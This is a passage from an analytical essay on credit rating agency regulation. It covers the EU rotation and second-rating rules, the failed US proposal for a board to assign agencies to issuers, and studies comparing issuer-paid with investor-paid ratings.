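The argument for rotation is that an agency has less reason to please a client it will soon lose. Suppose an originator pays an agency €5 million a year, and the agency hopes to keep the business for another ten years. A strict rating that drives the client away would cost the agency up to €50 million. With a four-year limit, the most it can lose is €20 million, which falls to €5 million by the start of the fourth year. A successor might also reassess the borrower and expose an inflated rating.

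The EU's rule mostly lacks that second benefit. The outgoing agency keeps monitoring its old deals and the new agency is hired only for new ones, so nobody has to re-examine the ratings most likely to be inflated.

Rotation also lets the issuer choose the next agency. Every four years it could collect preliminary opinions and hire the most generous agency, which would create more opportunities for rating shopping than a continuing contract. An agency about to lose a client would need to replace the income, and other issuers would know how strict it had been. A client can also return after the ban. A fixed term reduces what an agency can earn from one client, but the agency would still want to be known as easy to work with, and that reputation matters most in a market with few large arrangers.

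Companies and banks objected more to the cost. A first rating takes much more work than monitoring an old one, and one bank told ESMA that new analysts need a long time to understand the bank in detail. Ratings might also change suddenly when an agency with a different method took over, even if the borrower had not changed. These objections to rotation are good ones for corporate debt, where an agency's knowledge of the borrower builds up over years, but weaker for one-off structured deals.

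For re-securitizations, the more serious problem was a shortage of agencies. Only Moody's, S&P, Fitch and DBRS had ever rated them in the EU, and the 2013 regulation requires two ratings for each deal. An originator that hired two agencies would have two left when the ban began. If it hired three, which was fairly common, it would have one left and could not legally get a new deal rated. Lawmakers had hoped rotation would attract new agencies, but an agency had no reason to build a team for a market with no deals.

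The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, an industry group, raised a more basic problem with the four-agency exemption. The issuer is supposed to work out how many agencies rate the originator's other re-securitizations, but it often has no connection to the originator. The originator may not know that somebody has repackaged securities backed by its loans.

ESMA reported that no agency had rated a new re-securitization in the EU between June 20, 2013, when the rotation rule took effect, and ESMA's 2015 review. The re-securitization market had not revived after the crisis, and ESMA conceded that it had been a poor place to try rotation. The EU's experience therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a fixed term makes agencies stricter.

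Of the 62 respondents to ESMA's survey, 30 opposed extending rotation to other debt, and only three, an issuer and two small agencies, supported it. This is not surprising, since more than half of the respondents were issuers, who would have had to pay for the change. The lack of support from investors is more telling because they were supposed to benefit, though only 11 of them replied.

### Second ratings and smaller agencies

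Since 2013 an issuer that wants a rating for a structured security has had to hire at least two agencies, which must work independently and have no ownership ties to each other. Lawmakers hoped that a second opinion would make investors less dependent on any single agency and restore confidence in these securities. Confidence was low because, by ESMA's figures, the share of structured securities in the EU rated below investment grade had risen from 6% before the crisis to 29% in 2014.

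The two-rating requirement changed very little, because most issuers already bought two ratings. The European Central Bank also required two before it would accept a structured security as collateral. Only one issuer told ESMA that the rule had made it buy an extra rating, which cost about €70,000.

There is little reason to expect a second rating to prevent inflated ratings when the issuer picks both agencies. Most AAA mortgage tranches in the American housing boom had at least two ratings. A mandatory second rating stops an issuer from publishing a single flattering opinion, but the issuer can still ask four agencies and hire the two most lenient.

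Another article encourages issuers to use smaller agencies. An issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the EU market. It doesn't have to hire one, but must record the fact if it doesn't.

National regulators are responsible for enforcing this rule, but by 2015 they had not fully done so, and few issuers knew about it. Only DBRS reported gaining from it, but DBRS had been growing at about the same pace before 2013. The definition of a small agency is based on total revenue across all types of rating, so an agency that dominates structured securities in a particular country can still count as small.

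An obstacle that is harder to remove is that some investors consider only ratings from the three largest agencies. Even if an issuer seriously considers a smaller agency, it gains nothing from that agency's rating if investors ignore it.

### Preliminary opinions, fees and owners

A less prominent provision of the 2013 regulation addresses ratings shopping more directly. It requires an agency to list on its website every borrower or security submitted to it for an initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hires the agency. The agency does not have to publish its opinion.

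In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, that disclosure would be enough to stop ratings shopping. In practice, a buyer would have to search several websites before each purchase. A bank that can run an agency's model itself may also be able to estimate the agency's rating without submitting anything.

The regulation also says that an agency's fee must not depend on the rating or any other outcome of its work, must reflect actual costs, and must not discriminate between clients. It does not expressly require an issuer to pay if it decides not to hire the agency after an unwelcome preliminary opinion, which is the payment that matters most for catering. ESMA could not fine an agency merely for charging too much, because the list of punishable offenses did not include this. More than half of the issuers that responded in 2015 complained that some of the largest agencies kept raising their fees.

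The ownership rules address pressure from an agency's shareholders. Anyone who owns 5% or more of one agency may not own 5% or more of another outside the same group, except through diversified funds. An agency may not rate a company if a shareholder with 10% or more of the agency owns 10% or more of that company or sits on its board. If the agency has already rated the company, it must disclose the conflict immediately and consider whether to change or withdraw the rating. At the 5% level, the agency only has to disclose the shareholder's stake or board seat.

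In 2016 the Commission still thought it unclear how the shareholding limits would work in practice, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)664*. ESMA later enforced the rules on shareholders' conflicts by fining Fitch and Moody's. The rules are sensible, but an agency with no conflicted owners still depends on the issuers that hire it.

### Suing an agency in Europe

The 2013 regulation lets investors and issuers claim damages from an agency even if they have no contract with it. They can claim only if the agency broke one of the regulation's listed rules, either intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating.

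Suppose a pension fund loses €20 million on a AAA tranche, and a salesperson at the rating agency had voted on the rating. The fund would have to give the court detailed information about the vote and show that the vote changed the rating. It would also have to show that it had reasonably relied on the rating and lost money because of the breach. A judge may take into account that the agency holds the evidence, but the regulation gives the fund no special means of getting it.

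Reasonable reliance is hard to prove because the same regulation forbids banks, insurers and funds to depend solely or mechanically on ratings. If a fund did no analysis of its own, it broke that rule, but if it did a thorough analysis, the agency can argue that it would have bought the tranche anyway. To address this, lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the duty to do one's own analysis should not stop a court from holding an agency liable.

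National law defines gross negligence, damage and most of the other important terms, so a claim based on the same facts could succeed in one country and fail in another. The article does not appear to have led to a significant award against an agency. Like the American provision, it does not cover honest but bad forecasts.

### Why the Commission left payment alone

The Commission considered replacing issuer payment before it proposed the 2013 rules. ESMA went over the main alternatives again in 2015.

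| Who would pay or choose | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Investors pay | They might not pay for ratings of small or speculative-grade companies, and EU funds would bear a cost that foreign funds avoided |
| Trading venues pay | Trading could move away from organized venues |
| An independent board assigns agencies | Agencies given work at random would have less reason to offer good ratings at a reasonable price |
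| A government hires the agency | It would have a conflict over ratings of its own debt and of state-owned companies |

The Commission concluded that every payment model creates conflicts of interest and decided not to prescribe one. ESMA agreed, and cited a 2014 survey by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, in which almost 60% of respondents from Europe, the Middle East and Africa took a similar view.

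The premise is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter because conflicts of interest can differ greatly in how much damage they do. Neither the survey nor ESMA's consultation measured that damage. The consultation's respondents were also mostly issuers and agencies, who had built their business around the existing arrangement.

Agencies could already charge both issuers and investors. Of the 23 agencies or groups whose business models ESMA listed in September 2015, 12 charged both, 10 charged only issuers, and one, the Economist Intelligence Unit, charged only investors. An agency that also sells subscriptions may still earn most of its money from issuers, so the count is weak evidence of which side puts more commercial pressure on agencies.

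ESMA advised the Commission to wait for the 2013 rules to take effect before adding more, and to reconsider in three to five years. The European Commission published its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* in October 2016. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission report on CRA Regulation* (2016), the Commission did not think it appropriate to extend the rules on structured securities to other financial products, so the rotation rule did not change. It also saw no need for a European agency to rate government debt, or for a European rating foundation to rate everything else.

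### Market shares and the British version

The EU market was highly concentrated when the 2013 rules were introduced. Keogh, citing ESMA's first calculation, reported that Moody's and S&P together had more than 70% of the market by 2012 revenue and Fitch had almost 18%. The other 19 agencies or groups were all below the 10% threshold. ESMA still publishes market shares for issuers to consult, most recently in its *CRA Market Share Report* (2025).

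The United Kingdom copied the EU rules into its own law when it left the single market at the end of 2020, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over supervision from ESMA. The UK kept the four-year limit on re-securitizations, according to Better Regulation's *Maximum duration of the contractual relationship with a credit rating agency* (2020).

The FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* likewise marks which agencies fall below the 10% line. S&P had 34.9% of the British market that year, and Moody's and Fitch had 28.4% each. Their combined share fell only from 92.1% in 2021 to 91.6%, and most of the change in individual shares was from Moody's to Fitch. British issuers can choose among six smaller agencies, which together have about 8% of the market.

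## The plan to assign agencies to issuers and why it was not adopted

The United States came closer than Europe to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would pick the first agency to rate each new structured security. By July, Congress had replaced that provision with an instruction to the SEC to study the idea. The SEC has never adopted it or any alternative.

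### How the board would have worked

Senators Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, proposed the board as an amendment to the Senate's financial reform bill. The full text is in an appendix to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). A bank with a new mortgage security to sell would have followed this procedure.

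1. The SEC sets up a Credit Rating Agency Board with an odd number of members. Representatives of investors hold a majority of the seats. Issuers and rating agencies have at least one seat each, and at least one member is independent.
2. Agencies apply to the board to join a pool for each kind of structured security, and show that they have the staff and technical ability to rate it.
3. The bank asks the board for a first rating. It may not ask an agency directly.
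4. The board picks an agency from the pool by a published method, such as a lottery or a rota, and may not consider which agency the bank would prefer. The agency can refuse the job, but it must explain why in writing.
5. The bank pays the agency a reasonable fee. Agencies set their own fees unless the board decides that it needs to make rules about them.
6. Each year the board evaluates every agency in the pool, looking at how the rated securities performed and how accurate the agency was compared with the others. Agencies that do well can get more assignments, and agencies that do badly can get fewer.

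The issuer would still have paid for the rating but would no longer have chosen the agency. This could have made a large difference, because issuers influence ratings mainly by threatening to take their business elsewhere. Random assignment removes the bias that comes from rating shopping, since an honest agency picked at random gives the correct rating on average. An agency also has less reason to cater to a bank that can't send it the next deal.

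Agencies would still have had some reasons to please the bank. The plan covered only structured securities, so a large bank would have kept choosing the agencies that rated its ordinary bonds. The bank could also have bought additional ratings of a mortgage security from any agency, as long as it told the public which rating came from the agency the board had chosen.

### From the Senate vote to Section 939F

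The Senate adopted the amendment on May 13, 2010, by 64 votes to 35, and passed the whole bill a week later. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the amendment with Section 939F. In *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, Dyess (2015) attributes the change to an outcry from the rating industry. This is plausible, but Dyess offers no evidence for it.

Section 939F gave the SEC two years to study assigned ratings and report to Congress. The SEC then had to write rules setting up an assignment system if it judged that the public interest or investor protection called for one. It had to use the Franken-Wicker system unless it determined that an alternative would serve the public and investors better.

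The last part favors the board less strongly than it appears to, because the SEC could first decide whether any system was necessary. Congress also set a deadline only for the study, so the SEC could do nothing indefinitely without having to show that another system was better.

The study began slowly, with the SEC asking for comments in May 2011. Its staff reviewed 32 letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, was studying the question separately. The GAO's *Alternative Compensation Models for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2012) reports that a number of the letters favored the board, but slightly more opposed any change to the payment model. So few letters are weak evidence about the plan's merits, but they did leave the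 SEC without a clear show of support.

SEC staff published their report on December 18, 2012, five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the report examined three courses of action: assigning agencies to issuers, improving the Rule 17g-5 program for unsolicited ratings, or paying agencies in some other way. The staff did not choose among them and recommended a roundtable.

More than 25 experts attended the roundtable on May 14, 2013. Wicker told them it was time to move beyond studies, Carrier Management reported, but all three large agencies opposed the plan. S&P's president, Douglas Peterson, said it could create new conflicts and would be costly and slow to introduce. Other critics wanted the SEC to fix its rule on unsolicited ratings instead. That July, Wicker and Franken urged the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, to issue rules (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Sens.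 Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform*, 2013). The SEC's final rules of August 2014 did not include an assignment system.

### The advisory committee's attempt in 2019 and 2020

The idea came back through the Fixed Income Market Structure Advisory Committee, which the SEC had set up in 2017 to advise it on bond markets. Early in 2019 the committee asked Amy McGarrity, the chief investment officer of Colorado's public pension fund, to chair a subcommittee on credit ratings. According to the Credit Rating Research Initiative's *Protecting Against Credit Rating Agency Transgression in the CLO Market* (2020), Wicker and three other senators added some pressure in February 2020 by writing to the SEC about press reports that agencies had loosened their criteria and then won more business.

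In the same month as McGarrity's testimony to Congress (*Testimony of Amy Copeland McGarrity*, 2021), the subcommittee published a discussion document that went further than Franken and Wicker had, proposing to assign agencies at random to corporate bonds as well as structured securities, with at least two agencies for each issue. An oversight body would set the fees and collect them from issuers. Once the system had matured, agencies with better records would have a greater chance of selection.

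Several commenters and some subcommittee members objected. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, warned that the assignment model could lower the quality of ratings and create new conflicts. The subcommittee dropped the idea and turned to milder ones, which the full committee approved on June 1, 2020. The vote was 16 to 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Advisory Panel Seeks More Credit Rating Agency Disclosures* (2020).

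The committee wanted agencies to publish the rating their model implied and explain any material difference from the final rating. Agencies already had to keep a record of this for SEC examiners, and the proposal would have opened it to investors. The committee also wanted issuers to disclose how they chose their agencies and, for structured deals, name any agency that had rated the deal but had not been disclosed. This disclosure is close to the remedy for ratings shopping in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

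The committee's remaining, weaker proposal was that the SEC explore letting bondholders vote periodically on whether to ratify the issuer's choice of agencies, as shareholders do with auditors. FA Magazine's *Bond Market's Toughest Problems Go Unresolved* points out that people who already own a bond have much the same interest in a high rating as the issuer, since a downgrade lowers the bond's price. They would be more likely to vote against an agency for being too strict than for being too generous.

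In its 2021 briefing *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets*, the Structured Finance Association, a trade group that opposed the assignment plan, says the committee rejected it. McGarrity, who supported the plan, says the members did not reach a consensus. Her version seems more accurate, because the subcommittee apparently gave up on the plan before the full committee could vote on it.

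The SEC does not appear to have adopted any of the committee's recommendations. Congressional staff wrote in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Bond Rating Agencies* (2021) that the SEC had taken no action to reform issuer payment since 2013. At a hearing in July 2021, House members considered a draft bill by Representative Brad Sherman to create an assignment board for both corporate and asset-backed debt, but it did not become law. Section 939F is still in force.

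### Other ways to pay

The GAO counted seven alternative payment models in January 2012. Several of them also changed who would choose the agency.

| Model | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Random selection | A clearinghouse picks an agency at random for each new security, and the issuer pays. |
| Investor-owned agency | Large investors set up their own agency. The issuer must buy one rating from it and one from an agency of the issuer's choice. |
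| Stand-alone | Agencies sell nothing but ratings. Fees on the first sale of a security and on later trades pay for them. |
| Designation | Any agency may rate a new security. The issuer pays the fee, and investors decide which agencies receive it. |
| User-pay | Everyone who holds rated debt, or relies on a rating in a contract, must pay an agency. Auditors check that they have done so. |
| Alternative user-pay | A public body invites agencies to bid for the job of rating a group of securities, and buyers of debt cover the cost. |
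| Issuer and investor pay | Issuers and investors both pay fees into a common fund, which pays the agencies. |

Nobody had put any of the proposals into practice, and some were little more than outlines. A few of the proposers told the GAO that they saw no point in working out the details because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to be interested. The SEC contacted the proposers only later, on the GAO's recommendation.

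The user-pay model goes furthest in removing the issuer's influence, but it has to solve the problem that investors can use a rating without paying once it is public. The photocopier may have created this problem around 1970. Auditors might catch a pension fund that held rated bonds without a contract with an agency, but they would be less likely to catch one that read a rating and decided not to buy the bonds.

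Rhee (2014) proposed in *Incentivizing Credit Rating Agencies under the Issuer Pay Model* that issuers continue to choose and pay their agencies, but that the three large agencies compete for a bonus. Each would put a share of its revenue, for example 5%, into a pool. At regular intervals, an independent body would measure the accuracy of their ratings, and the most accurate agency would receive the pool.

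Because the agencies differ in size, Rhee splits the contest in two. If 5% of revenue is $120 million for S&P, $100 million for Moody's and $50 million for Fitch, S&P contributes only $100 million, to match Moody's, and the pool is $250 million. All three compete for $150 million of it, and S&P and Moody's compete for the other $100 million.

| Result | S&P | Moody's | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's beats both | −$100 million | +$150 million | −$50 million |
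| Fitch is best, S&P beats Moody's | $0 | −$100 million | +$100 million |

But the other 95% of revenue would still depend on issuers. If three agencies each earned $1 billion a year, the pool would be $150 million. An agency whose stricter standards raised its chance of winning from one in three to two in three would gain an expected $50 million a year. If those standards also drove away 10% of its business, it would lose $100 million in fees. Rhee argues that the agencies are profitable enough to give up as much as 25% of revenue. At that level, the same improvement would be worth $250 million, more than the lost fees. But the contest rewards an agency only for beating the other two, so one agency would collect the bonus even if all three had inflated their ratings.

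### Extra ratings and reluctant agencies

SEC staff doubted that the Franken-Wicker board would reduce issuers' influence much, since an issuer could still shop for other ratings to publish beside the assigned one. In the earlier example of a $1 billion deal, three agencies require credit support of 13%, 14% and 16%. A bank that can choose hires the two most lenient agencies and sells $860 million as AAA. If the board assigns the strictest agency, it will approve only $840 million as AAA, but the bank can still buy AAA ratings from the other two for the next $20 million.

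Supporters can reasonably reply that the bank could add other ratings to the assigned one but could not hide it. Investors would see a disagreement about the $20 million instead of two matching AAA ratings. Any effect would depend on how investors used the ratings. Some bond indexes, for example, use the middle of three ratings, which would still be AAA. Dyess argues that the board would have to make issuers use the ratings it provided.

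The staff also worried that some agencies would not apply to join the pool. In 2011 the three largest agencies accounted for about 94% of outstanding ratings on structured securities, by the SEC's figures. Their refusal to accept expert liability had stopped the market in a day in 2010. If they had stayed out of the pool, a bank could have bought an assigned rating from a small agency to satisfy the law and then hired Moody's and S&P as usual. Investors who trusted only the large agencies would have ignored the assigned rating, and the plan would only have added a small cost for issuers.

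But staying out would have cost the large agencies the fee for every first rating and helped smaller competitors build the track record they lacked. Congress could also have prevented a boycott by making membership of the pool a condition of registration for structured securities. The combination of extra ratings and absent agencies seems the most serious practical objection, but better drafting could have dealt with much of it.

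### Measuring performance and rewarding effort

Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objects in *Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) that an agency that gets its share of deals by lottery has no reason to do more than an average job, so ratings might become less biased but also less accurate. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in a letter to the SEC that agencies publish detailed methods partly to impress investors and attract issuers who want a respected rating, and that they might stop investing in better methods if that no longer brought in business.

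Franken and Wicker had tried to prevent this by linking assignments to performance. But performance is hard to measure for highly rated debt, which seldom defaults. For example, a careful agency and a lax one might each rate 500 AAA securities. If each security has a 0.1% chance of default per year at the careful agency and a 0.2% chance at the lax one, the expected number of defaults after three years is 1.5 for the careful agency and three for the lax one. Even if all the defaults were independent, the lax agency would have no more defaults than the careful one about a third of the time. Telling the two apart would take much longer with mortgage securities, because they depend on the same house prices. Mandel thinks a fair measure has to cover an entire credit cycle, and that new agencies would learn to game any measure the board chose.

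The reward also has to exceed the cost of careful work. If an agency rates 60 assigned deals a year and careful work adds $100,000 to the cost of each, it spends an extra $6 million a year. Ten extra assignments at a profit of $500,000 each would bring in only $5 million. The board would have to offer more than that or let the reward last for several years, and it would sometimes reward the wrong agency.

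These are real weaknesses, but the plan did not depend entirely on measuring performance. A lottery stops issuers from choosing the most lenient agency even if nobody knows which agency is best. It would also make the measurement fairer, because random assignment would give every agency a similar mix of deals. At present agencies rate the deals that issuers bring them, so a poor record may reflect weak deals. The objection about effort also depends on the premise that agencies now work harder because issuers can choose among them, although before 2008 agencies won business through leniency at least as much as skill. In a randomized trial in India, assigned pollution auditors reported more accurately than auditors chosen by the factories, though the trial also changed their pay and supervision.

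### Official approval and legal authority

Scott Garrett, a Republican congressman from New Jersey, told the 2013 roundtable that assigning an agency would be "a tacit endorsement" of its rating. He believed the government had caused much of the trouble by writing ratings into its rules, and he wanted regulators to finish removing them before doing anything else.

The amendment required every assigned rating to carry a disclaimer that no federal agency had evaluated or approved it. Investors might well have ignored the disclaimer, but SEC registration already gives ratings some official standing, so assignment would have added to an existing problem. Removing ratings from the rules was also compatible with assignment, and Congress ordered the removal in the same law that told the SEC to consider assignment.

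The Structured Finance Association goes further and warns that a quasi-governmental board would determine companies' cost of capital. This is exaggerated, because the board would have chosen the agency, and the agency would have decided the rating. Mandel raises a more convincing worry, that an agency that depended on a public body for work might hesitate to downgrade US government debt.

Some of the letters to the SEC also questioned its legal authority. The answer depended on the model, according to the GAO, and the people who proposed the models disagreed about whether they would need new legislation. The objection looks weak against the Franken-Wicker board, since Section 939F expressly directed the SEC to establish an assignment system for structured securities if it found one necessary. It is stronger against the subcommittee's 2020 plan, because Section 939F does not cover corporate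 bonds, and against a system that would force investors to pay.

The plan also raised a constitutional question. The Reason Foundation argued that ratings are opinions protected by the First Amendment, and compared assigning agencies to the government deciding which newspapers may cover a story. The comparison is not very close, because any agency could still have published its own rating of any security, and an agency that the board selected could have refused the work. But no court has ruled on such a system, and the agencies would probably have sued.

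### The case for leaving payment alone

Mandel also argues for issuer payment. Ratings help a mutual fund or insurer judge the bonds it buys, and they help the fund's customers and regulators judge the fund. The second use requires public ratings. Because issuers pay, agencies can publish their ratings and methods for free, and investors, journalists and academics can check them. Mandel adds that agencies know every boom ends in a crisis, after which investigators will go through their decisions.

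Charging investors would replace issuers' influence with investors' influence. Before buying a bond, an investor wants a cautious rating, because the bond will then pay a higher yield. After buying it, the investor would like the agency to be slow to downgrade the bond, so that its portfolio looks safe. There are also fewer large investors than issuers, so losing one could hurt an agency more than losing an issuer.

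As evidence that the existing system produces useful information, Mandel combines figures from Moody's and S&P on how the ratings of 2006 turned out.

| Rating in 2006 | Mortgage securities in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

The agencies did rank these securities in roughly the right order. But investors in the top grade had not expected a default rate of around one in five. The figures defend the agencies' ability to compare risks much better than they defend the level of the ratings. (A default need not mean a large loss, which helps to reconcile the 22% with Ospina and Uhlig's finding that AAA mortgage securities lost only 2.3% on average.)

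The argument about free public ratings is stronger, and it explains why so many reformers let issuers keep paying and tried to change only who chose the agency. But it is an argument against making investors pay, and the Franken-Wicker board would have kept ratings public and free. Most of Mandel's case for issuer payment is therefore compatible with the board.

### Why the plan failed politically

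None of the practical objections clearly ruled out the plan. The SEC could have tried the board on one type of security for a few years and dropped it if it failed. Politics also helps explain why the SEC never tried the board.

The large agencies spoke against the plan in 2013, and trade groups and Moody's sent objections to the advisory committee in 2020. McGarrity's account links the 2020 objections directly to the subcommittee's decision to drop assignment. The link is less certain for 2010 and 2013. The industry opposed the plan publicly, but nobody seems to have documented that this changed the minds of the negotiators in Congress or the SEC's commissioners.

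The most important reason was probably that the law gave the SEC discretion over whether to adopt the plan. It set no deadline for a rule, so the SEC could leave the plan alone without making or explaining a decision. The SEC also had a lot of compulsory work, which made an optional and contested system easy to postpone. As of January 2012, according to the GAO, it had issued final rules for all or part of only some of the nine sets of rules on rating agencies that the Dodd-Frank Act required. Some commissioners may simply have disliked the idea. Hester Peirce told the advisory committee in February 2020 that every payment model "brings with it its own set of conflicts", according to the Structured Finance Association's *SFA Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting* (2020).

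The collapse of the market for private mortgage securities may also have made reform seem less urgent, since few banks were still selling the product that had caused the scandal. This is a reasonable guess, but no good documentary evidence supports it. Trying the board in a small market would have carried little risk, although Europe's experience with re-securitizations shows that a market can be too small for a trial to show much.

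Franken's departure from the Senate is a weaker explanation for why the plan was not adopted. He resigned in January 2018, more than three years after the SEC had finished its rules without an assignment system, and Wicker was still pressing the SEC in 2020.

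## What happened where someone other than the issuer paid

The SEC never tried the assignment board, so nobody knows how it would have affected American mortgage ratings. But issuers have not always paid for ratings, and a few agencies still charge investors. Comparisons of the two arrangements suggest that issuer payment raises ratings somewhat, but they give much less support for having investors pay instead. The best evidence that the party being examined shouldn't choose its examiner comes from pollution audits in India.

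### S&P's switch in 1974

S&P started charging companies for bond ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's. During those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

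Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Comparing the two agencies removes the effect of anything that changed both agencies' ratings equally. Suppose a recession had lowered both agencies' ratings by half a category while S&P's new fees raised its own by a fifth of a category. S&P's ratings would have fallen, but the gap with Moody's would have narrowed by a fifth of a category.

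The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five from A to AA. If a category means a full letter grade, that is roughly 0.6 notches, close to the half-notch bias that White thought would be hard for outsiders to detect. The increase reduced the bond's yield by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. On a 20-year bond, the savings would total about $1 million before discounting.

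Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A new rating method or a more optimistic view of companies in general should have raised the other bonds' ratings too, so this pattern is better evidence of issuer influence than the average increase.

The higher ratings may not have been inflated, though. S&P may have been too strict while investors paid, and the fact that it later matched Moody's doesn't show which level was right. S&P may also have learned more about companies once they became its clients. Better information should lower some ratings and raise others, but companies are keener to share good news than bad, so ratings could still have risen overall. The evidence also comes from a single switch by one agency, half a century ago, in ordinary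 corporate bonds. It supports the view that payment had a modest effect in that market, but it doesn't show how large the effect was in mortgage securities, where a few arrangers had much more bargaining power.

### Fast ratings and stable ratings

More recent studies compare agencies that operate at the same time but charge different customers. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency that sells subscriptions. Moody's ratings changed less often but were slower to reflect a rising risk of default. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers by risk more accurately.

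Rating agencies are slow to downgrade partly by choice. Suppose 100 investment-grade companies report a bad quarter, 80 of them soon recover, and five of the other 20 default within a year. A fast agency might downgrade all 100 to speculative grade at once and later reverse most of the downgrades. A slow agency might wait six months and downgrade only the 20 that had not recovered. An investor who can sell at any time would prefer the early warning, even though 95 of the 100 warnings would be false. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds would prefer the slow agency, because the fast one would make it sell the bonds of 80 companies that soon recovered.

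Cornaggia and Cornaggia accounted for Moody's reluctance to change its ratings and found that the ratings still lagged, so a preference for stability does not fully explain the delay. Their result on ranking also reflects poorly on Moody's, though poor ranking is not in itself evidence of inflated ratings.

Such agencies also differ in their information and methods. Issuer-paid agencies get private information that investor-paid ones mostly lack, which ought to make their ratings more accurate. If Moody's knew more and still did worse, the comparison may understate the harm from its incentives. But a statistical model based on public accounts reacts automatically, whereas a committee that has just met the finance director may have heard a plausible reason to wait. Some of the difference in speed could therefore come from the method of analysis and would remain if investors paid Moody's.

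The evidence for Egan-Jones, another investor-paid agency, is more mixed. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared its corporate ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and its accuracy was similar or lower. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings. However, Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

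A tie in accuracy could still hide a bias. S&P might lose some accuracy by pleasing issuers and gain more from private information, in which case it would be better still if somebody else paid it. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, conclude that where S&P rated a company above Egan-Jones, the gap partly reflected inflation and not just an honest difference of opinion. (James had been a paid expert for S&P in litigation over structured securities, so the conclusion at least doesn't flatter a former client.)

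### What S&P did when Egan-Jones was watching

An investor-paid agency might be useful even if its ratings are no better than issuer-paid ones, because investors can compare the two. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, examined S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes contained more information. The market also reacted more strongly to those changes, according to a digest of the study, CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014).

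Becker and Milbourn found the reverse when Fitch grew. S&P's and Moody's ratings rose and became less informative. The source of the competitor's income could explain the difference. Fitch competed for the same issuers, so S&P could lose a client by being stricter than Fitch. Egan-Jones sold to investors, so it could not take an issuer's business by being lenient, and its lower ratings could embarrass S&P. Egan-Jones also had paying customers for its second opinions, unlike an agency that publishes an unsolicited rating under Rule 17g-5.

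Xia's finding has other possible explanations. Egan-Jones presumably chose to cover companies its subscribers were worried about, and S&P might have started watching those companies more closely anyway. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, particularly where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. S&P's ratings could therefore have improved because it had better public information, without any change in its incentives. Investors benefit either way, but only a change in S&P's incentives would be evidence about catering.

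### China Bond Rating

According to *Can “Investor-Pay” Model Really Improve the Rating Quality of Rating Agencies?*, China Bond Rating opened in Beijing in 2010 as the country's first investor-paid agency. It had government backing. In *Information asymmetry and credit rating*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe its business model as a mixture of investor payment and a public utility.

Using ratings from 2006 to 2015, Hu and colleagues found that the established, issuer-paid agencies' ratings became less inflated and more informative after China Bond Rating entered the market. *What role does the investor-paid rating agency play in China?* (Huang and Shen, 2019) reaches much the same conclusion. Established agencies were more likely to downgrade an issuer, or less likely to upgrade it, if China Bond Rating also covered it. Huang and Shen interpret this as a response to a competitor.

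These results agree with Xia's, which makes it less likely that the American finding was a fluke of one small agency. But they don't isolate the effect of investor payment, because a government-backed agency might worry its competitors for reasons unrelated to its subscribers. There were also hardly any defaults to check the ratings against. The first default on a publicly offered Chinese bond came in 2014, near the end of the period Hu and colleagues studied.

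China Bond Rating did not end rating inflation in China. Caixin Global's *Why China's Rating Agencies Can't Stop Inflating Grades* (2026) reports that 30% of ratings were AAA, and that agencies made 394 positive adjustments in 2025 and 61 negative ones. In April 2026 an agency cut one company, Qingdao Shanghe, by only one notch, from AAA to AA-plus, after it defaulted on a debt of 100 million yuan (about $15 million). The company had been overdue on other debts since early 2025.

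Chinese investors help to keep ratings high. Caixin Global reports that they demand top grades and that the country has no market for high-yield bonds, so a company with an accurate BB rating might find no buyers. An agency that charges investors can't change that by itself. In 2021 five government agencies tried to reduce the demand for ratings more directly by ending compulsory ratings for many kinds of bonds, according to Caixin Global's *Rating Industry Faces Widespread Bubble, Investor-Pays Model Under New Trial* (2025). As the title indicates, China was also trying the investor-pays model again.

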